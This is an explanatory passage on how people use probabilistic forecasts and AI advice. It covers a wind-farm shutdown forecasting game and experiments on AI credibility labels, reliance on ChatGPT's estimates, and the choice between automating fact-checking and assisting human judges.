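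| Choice | Shutdown | No shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Sell 100% | −5,000 | +5,000 |
| Sell 50% | 0 | +2,500 |

The payoffs penalise overselling because a farm that promises power and then shuts down has to buy replacement power at a high price. A farm that has sold too little can usually turn its turbines down and lose only the income from the unsold power.

### Working out one sale

If the chance of a shutdown is 40%, selling everything has an expected income of 0.6 × 5,000 − 0.4 × 5,000 = 1,000, and selling half has one of 0.6 × 2,500 = 1,500. Selling half is therefore the better choice, even though the farm will probably keep running. At a 20% chance, the expected income is 3,000 from selling everything and 2,000 from selling half.

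Under the cost rule used for opening a bearing, the player should sell half when the probability of a shutdown is above one third. Selling half when no shutdown comes costs the player 2,500, and selling everything when one does come costs 5,000, so the threshold is 2,500 / (2,500 + 5,000).

When the chance of a shutdown is between 33% and 50%, a player should expect no shutdown but still sell half. Players can't tell this from a deterministic forecast, because a line that stays below 25 metres per second could go with a 5% or a 40% chance of a shutdown. According to IEA Wind, players judged whether a shutdown would happen and decided how much to sell. Comparing these answers could show whether they took the costs into account or just acted on the outcome they thought more likely.

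The threshold depends on the generous assumption that a player who sold half loses nothing in a shutdown. A real farm that shut down completely would still have to replace the half it had sold. If that cost 2,500, selling everything instead of half would add only 2,500 to the loss, and the threshold would rise to 50%. The right choice at 40% would then be to sell everything.

### Reading the probability from a graph

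Players saw graphs with percentiles rather than a figure such as "40%". The percentiles show how the forecasts spread out at each hour. If the 80th percentile of wind speed at 2 a.m. is 25 metres per second, 20% of the forecasts for that hour are at or above that speed.

But the payoffs depended on whether a shutdown happened at any hour. Suppose 15 of 75 forecasts cross the limit at 2 a.m. and a different 15 cross it at 5 a.m. The graph suggests a 20% chance at each time, yet 30 of the 75 forecasts, or 40%, contain a crossing. A player who reads 20% from the graph will sell everything when selling half is better. The display causes this mistake, even if the player understands probability.

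An example from Möhrlen and colleagues shows how hard the graphs are to read. The deterministic forecasts give little or no sign of a shutdown. In the ensemble, the 80th and 90th percentiles of wind speed indicate the risk, and the 10th to 40th percentiles of power show the resulting dip. Read literally, the wind graph implies a chance of a shutdown of roughly 20% and the power graph roughly 40%, which are on opposite sides of the one-third threshold. The 40% may be too high, because a dip in power may not mean a complete shutdown.

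IEA Wind sketched a rule that players might use instead of calculating. They would check whether the forecast wind is close to the limit and, if it is, whether the power forecast drops at the same time. If either answer is no, they expect no shutdown. If both are yes, a shutdown has an unknown probability that depends on the uncertainty. The rule is quick, but in this second case the player still has to estimate the probability and compare it with one third.

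### What the players did

Players earned more after seeing the ensemble forecasts, and all the highest final balances came from decisions made with them. Final balances also varied less, with the range covering the middle half of the players 33% narrower than with deterministic forecasts. Most players said afterwards that they preferred probabilistic forecasts for extreme events, and many wanted a single "best guess" drawn inside the uncertainty bands.

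Möhrlen and colleagues think the narrower range would benefit companies whose traders work in shifts, since the result would depend less on who was on duty. But the range would also be narrow if players all made the same wrong decisions. If everyone had sold half in every case, for example, all the balances would have been identical.

In one situation, the ensemble showed little uncertainty and players expected no shutdown, but selling everything turned out to be a mistake. Möhrlen and colleagues treat this as a wrong decision, but if the chance of a shutdown really was below one third, the players chose well and were unlucky. If the ensemble understated the chance, the error was in the forecast.

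Players always saw the deterministic forecasts first, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain in income came from the ensemble itself. The ensemble gave players both new information and a second chance to think, which could exaggerate its value. But people often change their minds too little, as Möhrlen and colleagues point out, and players might have used the ensemble better if they hadn't already made a decision.

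The result also applies mainly to unusual days. In *Insight on Human Decision-making from Probabilistic Forecast Games and Experience*, Möhrlen, Fleischhut and Bessa (2021) assumed that the worst 5% of forecasting periods cause 95% of the costs of forecast errors, and designed the game around such events. On a day with moderate wind, the chance of a shutdown is close to zero and the ensemble wouldn't change the decision. The researchers introduced the game at a workshop and then opened it to the public, so the players were not necessarily traders.

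### A fairer comparison

A later game, which IEA Wind (2022) dates to 2021 and 2022, was set instead at a wind farm in complex terrain. Each player made 40 decisions, some with only deterministic forecasts and the others with only ensembles. The two types came in separate blocks, and the order of the blocks was random, which corrected the earlier problem with the order. Players also rated their confidence in each decision from 50% to 100% and described their strategy.

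The ratings could be difficult to interpret. A player who sells half because of a 40% chance of a shutdown may be very confident that this is the best choice and still expect to regret it, because the farm will keep running in six out of ten such cases. A researcher who compares confidence with outcomes would call this player overconfident, even though the decision was right every time.

Möhrlen and colleagues also plan to study how people react to such false alarms, since a trader who has repeatedly lost income by being cautious may ignore the next warning. They acknowledge that the later game still doesn't give players an explicit probability of the event, and they propose adding probabilities as text. With a line such as "40% chance of a shutdown at some point in this period", players would no longer have to combine the hours by eye. Researchers could also see at what probability each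 player switches from selling everything to selling half, and compare that with one third.

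## Judging news and statements: when to assist and when to automate

People post far more claims online than professional fact-checkers can read, and some platforms now use algorithms to find the ones that may be false. A platform can show people the algorithm's output and leave the judgement to them, automate the decision by using the output directly, or automate some cases and give people the rest. To choose well, the platform needs to know how people respond to the algorithm and on which cases they are more accurate than the algorithm.

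### Real-or-fake labels next to other people's opinions

Readers on social media often see what others think of a story before they judge it themselves. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) recreated this by asking online workers to judge health headlines as real or fake. The workers saw the opinions of several earlier participants and an opinion the researchers had invented and attributed to an expert. Some also saw an AI's verdict, "real" or "fake", without a probability or any information about the AI's accuracy. The headlines were hard to judge; in a pilot study, people working alone were right about most of them only 50% to 60% of the time.

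In the first two experiments, with 201 and 208 people, the AI was always right and the expert was right half the time. For the second experiment, the researchers told participants that they had verified the experts' degrees. Their statistical model implies roughly these accuracies:

| Second experiment | Expert wrong | Expert right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI verdict | 45% | 59% |
| AI verdict, always right | 64% | 77% |

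The AI's verdict therefore helped slightly more than a verified expert's correct opinion. But anyone who followed every verdict would have scored 100%. Participants couldn't have known this, because nobody told them how accurate the AI was or gave them the right answers until the end.

A third experiment, with 373 people, used one AI that was right 80% of the time and another that was right 55% of the time. Converted roughly from standardised effects into percentage points, the results were:

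| AI's accuracy | Change in people's accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +11 points | −20 points |
| 55% | +14 points | −23 points |

The AI's wrong verdicts lowered people's accuracy more than its right ones raised it. Weighted by how often each occurred, these changes add up to a gain of about 5 points with the better AI, which matches the overall result, and a loss of 2 or 3 points with the worse one. At these rates, an AI has to be right a little over 60% of the time before its labels help. Lu and colleagues conclude that people could not tell the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones. The bare labels gave them little information for making that distinction.

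The labels had less effect on what people said they would share. A perfect AI widened the gap between their willingness to share real news and fake news, but the two imperfect ones made no clear difference overall.

In the groups with an AI, the earlier participants had also seen its verdicts, so their opinions partly repeated the AI's. In an exploratory analysis, correct opinions from peers helped people less when the AI had given the same verdict, which suggests that people discounted peers who might have copied the AI. If so, they handled overlapping evidence better than the radiologists did. But they may simply have paid less attention to their peers once they had an answer from the AI.

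### ChatGPT's advice on machine-written news

Recognising machine-written news is a separate task from judging whether news is true. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, a working paper last revised in February 2026, Fu and Hanaki (2024) gave students in Osaka 30 Japanese articles. Ten were written entirely by humans, ten entirely by GPT-2, an early language model, and ten began with human writing and ended with GPT-2's. The students estimated what percentage of each article a human had written, saw someone else's estimate, and could then revise their own.

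The researchers measured reliance with the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A student who first answers 40, sees advice of 80 and ends at 60 has a weight of 0.5.

| Source of advice | Average weight, 2023–24 | Average weight, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 0.59 | 0.51 |
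| Other students | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Linguists | not tested | 0.55 |

The 87 students in the main experiment thus gave ChatGPT's advice nearly twice the weight they gave each other's, though it was hardly any better. On a scale where 100 is a perfect estimate and answering 50 every time earns about 60, ChatGPT's advice averaged 72.1 and the students' 71.9. Fu and Hanaki stress that this difference is statistically significant and that better advice led to better answers, but 0.2 points is too small a gap to justify such different weights. When your own estimate and the advice are equally accurate, it is usually best to give each about half the weight, so the students relied slightly too much on ChatGPT and clearly too little on each other. Their final scores were still close, at 73.4 with ChatGPT's advice and 72.7 with other students'.

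Students in this experiment estimated the proportion of a text that was human-written, not the probability that it was, so 50 meant "half of this is human-written" rather than "I can't tell". The researchers instead asked ChatGPT to report its "belief in its authenticity" from 0 to 100. An 80 from ChatGPT could therefore mean fairly high confidence that the whole article was genuine, while a student would read it as "four fifths human-written".

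### Fact-checking with calibrated probabilities

People in a third project did see the probability that a statement was true. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) used it to work out which statements an AI should decide alone. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the radiology experiment. The latest version of the fact-checking paper is from August 2026.

The statements came from a public collection. Annotators had written them from Wikipedia pages and labelled them true or false. After removing unclear statements, the researchers had about 42,000, of which 65% were true. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading language model in mid-2024, and it had no internet access. For each statement, the researchers asked it "True or False" and compared the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false" as the first word of its answer. They then recalibrated the resulting scores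 by binning.

In July 2024, 1,501 US adults each judged whether 30 statements were true. The screen showed the statement, the AI's probability and a link to a Google search. Participants used a slider to give their own probability, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as "true". Participants learned the right answer after each statement. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and more accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of winning a $20 prize.

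Overall, participants were right 73.5% of the time. The AI alone, answering "true" whenever its probability was above 50%, would have been right 73.3% of the time. These averages don't show the large differences between confident and uncertain cases.

### Comparing people with the algorithm at each probability

Agarwal and colleagues define V(x) as the chance that a person who sees a calibrated probability x classifies the statement correctly. V(x) reflects everything the person does after seeing x, including searching the web, misjudging the evidence or giving up early.

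The alternative is to follow the algorithm. If x is 81%, answering "true" is right 81% of the time. If x is 24%, answering "false" is right 76% of the time. The accuracy of following the algorithm is therefore the larger of x and 1 − x, written max(x, 1 − x). The first stage gave these estimates:

| Probability shown (x) | Following the algorithm, max(x, 1 − x) | Person who sees x, V(x) |
|---|---|---|
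| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 65% | 65% | 67% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

On 1,000 statements that the AI rates 81% likely to be true, the AI alone gets 810 right, and people who see its probability get 790 right. They correct some of its mistakes but overrule more of its correct answers. On 1,000 statements that it rates 50% likely to be true, the AI alone gets 500 right, while people get 620 right because they can look things up.

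The two lines cross at about 33% and 69%. People do better than the AI between these points and worse outside them. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would never fall below the algorithm's line, since they could always ignore their own opinion and copy the algorithm. The shortfall at both ends therefore shows that participants gave the AI's confident probabilities too little weight compared with their own view.

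### Why the exact probability is worth showing

For statements that people will decide, the designer still has to choose what to tell them, and that choice depends on the shape of V(x). In this experiment, V(x) was lowest in the middle and rose towards both ends. It was approximately convex (a curve is convex if a straight line between any two points on it never runs below it).

Because the curve is convex, showing people an average instead of the exact probabilities can never increase the number of statements they should get right. If an algorithm gives 420 statements a probability of 24% and another 580 a probability of 81%, people who see the separate numbers should get 73% of the first group and 79% of the second right, or about 765 in total. If they see only the average for all 1,000 statements, 57%, they should get 640 right, because the average falls at a low point on the curve between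 two high ones.

The calculation assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability a message implies, not on its wording or on which probabilities it combines. People shown "57%" must be equally accurate whether every statement has a probability of 57% or 57% is an average. This assumption is unlikely to hold when people and the algorithm use the same evidence, because people will then also find the algorithm's confident cases easy. Here the overlap was small, as the correlation between the AI's probabilities and the answers of people working without it was 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones.

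V(x) isn't always convex. If people stop checking when the AI is confident, their accuracy can fall at the ends of the curve, and a vaguer message may then work better. Participants spent about 40% less time on statements the AI put at 100% than on those at 50%, but this didn't change the curve's general shape. The loan specialists who did better with a two-category message had no information that the algorithm lacked, so their best option was to follow it. Agarwal and colleagues find that a two-category message would also have been best in their own experiment if the goal had been agreement with the AI, but it was not best for accuracy because the participants had information the AI lacked.

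### Five ways of dividing the work

In September 2024, the researchers tested five policies on 2,000 new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under every policy. The researchers had predicted each policy's accuracy from the curve measured in July.

| Policy | Cases the AI decides | What people see on the rest | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation and exact probability | Below 33% or above 69% | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
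| Automation only | Below 39% or above 68% | 57% for every statement | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Exact probability only | None | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Three-level signal | None | 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| No assistance | None | 65% for every statement | 67.3% | 68.9% |

When people decided every case, seeing the AI's probability raised their accuracy by 3.5 points, but they still did slightly worse than the 73.3% the AI would have scored alone. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about raised overall accuracy to 74.9%, significantly above both people with the AI's help and the AI alone. This is complementarity, but it came mainly from people and the AI judging different statements.

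Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the others added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. V(x) is fairly flat in the middle, so a person who sees 45% or 60% does little better than one who sees 57% every time. The three-level signal also did as well as the exact probability. Participants still saw a number, so the result doesn't show that words or traffic-light colours would work equally well.

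The predictions were all within 1.6 points of the measured results. The largest error was for people without assistance, who did better than predicted. The researchers think this is because statements on which the AI is confident are also somewhat easier for people, which violates the assumption that only the stated probability matters. The totals for the two automation policies are partly calculated, since participants saw only the statements left for them. For the statements the AI judged, the researchers used the accuracy implied by its calibrated probabilities.

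Automation also saved a lot of time. Participants who saw the exact probability spent about 45 seconds on each statement. When the AI decided some statements and participants judged the rest, still with the exact probability, the average over all statements fell to about 20 seconds. For 1,000 statements, the work would drop from about 12 hours to under 6, while the number of right answers would rise from 723 to 749. The AI alone would get 733 right with no human work, so the participants add only 16 right answers, each taking about 20 minutes of work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong label does.

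Accuracy also gives both kinds of error equal weight. If one kind does more harm, the same method would work, but the platform would have to measure the harm from people's errors at each probability instead of their accuracy.

### Overconfidence instead of distrust

People can fall short of the algorithm's line because they distrust the algorithm or because they trust themselves too much, and the curve looks the same either way. To separate the two causes, Agarwal and colleagues used the answers people gave without assistance to estimate how good people's own evidence was, then worked out how they combined that evidence with the AI's probability.

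They found that overconfidence was the main problem. Correcting it would have raised participants' accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, out of the 2.2 they could have gained by combining the evidence perfectly. Correcting their underuse of the AI's probability would have added only 0.1 points. The raw answers also showed overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they called certainly true, 16% were false. Overconfidence was worst among people who hadn't looked anything up.

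The radiologists showed the opposite pattern. They gave their own judgement a weight slightly below 1 and the algorithm's a weight of only about 0.25. When the researchers fitted the same kind of model to the fact-checkers, they got a weight of 1.6 on the person's own evidence and 0.8 on the AI's. The two patterns can produce the same mistake. If the earlier inspector starts at 30% and sees an independent algorithm's 80%, the right answer is 63%. She ends at just over 40% with the radiologists' weights and at 44% with the fact-checkers', so in both cases she leaves a bearing closed that she should open.

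The radiologists' and fact-checkers' weights give different results when the person and the algorithm agree. If the person's own estimate is 70%, the right answer is 90%. The radiologists' weights give 75%, which is too cautious, and the fact-checkers' weights give 92%, which is slightly too extreme.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the two experiments also differed in the task, the feedback and the method of estimating people's evidence. The fact-checking analysis was not preregistered and relies on the assumption that everyone combines evidence in the same way.

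Exaggerating the AI's probabilities would be a poor remedy for either error. The researchers calculated what would happen if a designer displayed 100% for every statement the AI put at 75% or more, and 0% for every statement it put at 32% or less. If people kept taking the numbers at face value, accuracy would be 74.7%. Once they learned what the numbers meant, it would fall to 73.3%, just below the 73.5% predicted for showing the AI's actual probabilities, because the exaggerated numbers give people less information.

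### Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-4o is now an old model. Because V(x) describes people, not the AI, Agarwal and colleagues could combine the 2024 curve with probabilities from a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web. The results are projections for 5,000 of the statements and involved no new participants.

| Projected result | GPT-4o, no web search | GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search |
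|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Automation and exact probability | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People would still decide roughly one statement in seven, but this would raise accuracy by only 0.3 or 0.4 points over the AI alone. Most of those statements would be close to the 33% and 69% limits, where people and the AI are almost equally accurate. Having people decide every statement was projected to be slightly more accurate than the AI alone with GPT-4o, but with Sol it would be more than 3 points less accurate.

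Even the small remaining contribution from people may be an overestimate. GPT-4o had no web access, while the participants used outside sources for 64% of the statements, so they often had evidence that the AI lacked. Sol can run the same searches. If it still gives a statement a probability of 50% after searching, a person with Google would probably struggle with that statement too, so V(50%) could be well below the 62% measured in 2024.

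The 86.4% probably understates Sol's accuracy. The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer, and in 12 of them that answer was wrong or ambiguous. If that share held for all its apparent errors, only about 5% of Sol's answers would be real mistakes. Twenty statements are too few for a precise figure, but they show that faulty answer keys become a serious problem as models improve.

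### How the result compares with other experiments

The small loss when people decided every case fits a wider pattern. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text. Combinations tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI alone was better.

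The AI was better at fact-checking than people without assistance, with 73.3% against 68.9%. The meta-analysis would therefore predict a loss, and people who saw the exact probability did score slightly below the AI. But the same AI and participants produced a gain when each handled the cases they were better at. An average over many experiments can give a designer reason not to offer people advice on every case, but it doesn't show whether splitting the cases would work for a particular task. That depends on whether people beat the algorithm anywhere along the curve.

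A designer can also have an algorithm give advice only some of the time and leave every decision to a person. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2023), Noti and Chen tested an algorithm that considered the person's own judgement and offered advice only when it was likely to help. People made better decisions with this selective advice than with fixed advice that didn't depend on their judgement.

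Agarwal and colleagues did not test systems that ask for the person's view first, partly because people might exaggerate their answers to influence the result. They calculated that an ideal combination of participants' answers and the AI's probabilities would be right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for automation with the exact probability. Asking first would therefore add little where automation is allowed. Where it isn't, methods like Noti and Chen's could improve accuracy more, because the ideal is about 2 points above what people achieved with the exact probability in July and September combined.

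### Reasons to keep a person in the decision

Agarwal and colleagues included policies without automation because society may prefer people to make the final decision, possibly even in fact-checking. Having people decide everything led to 26 more mistakes per 1,000 statements than the best policy with automation. The difference rises to 37 in the projection for GPT-5.6 Sol.

One reason to keep a person involved despite the drawbacks is that a person can hear the other side. Fu and Hanaki describe cases in which software wrongly identified students' own writing as machine-written, leading to misconduct proceedings and delayed graduations. A student can show a teacher earlier drafts or explain how an essay came about. The software assesses only the text, and its high average accuracy doesn't help a student who is wrongly accused. A teacher can also be held accountable for the decision.

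Many public claims also lack the clear answers that these experiments relied on. The Wikipedia statements were politically neutral, and each health headline was either true or false. A political claim may be literally accurate but misleading, and people may disagree about which matters more. Calibrating a probability requires an agreed record of which past claims were true. If people dispute that record, the probability reflects the opinion of whoever labeled the claims, and a named person or panel should take responsibility for it.

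An algorithm that decides alone can go wrong without anyone noticing. Rumours change, so probabilities calibrated on last year's claims may not fit this year's. But having a person approve every case is a weak safeguard if that person has no time to check or usually copies the algorithm's verdict. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, participants had the final say on every headline, but wrong verdicts still misled them.

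A platform can get much of the protection at lower cost by automating the cases where the AI's confidence is high, letting anyone affected appeal to a person, and checking a random sample of the automated decisions. With GPT-4o, the AI would have decided about 545 of every 1,000 statements, so checking one in twenty of those would mean about 27 checks. The checkers should judge each statement before seeing the AI's verdict. They would need more time and skill than the participants in the experiment, who were right only 69% of the time without assistance. The platform could also use their answers to recalibrate the AI.
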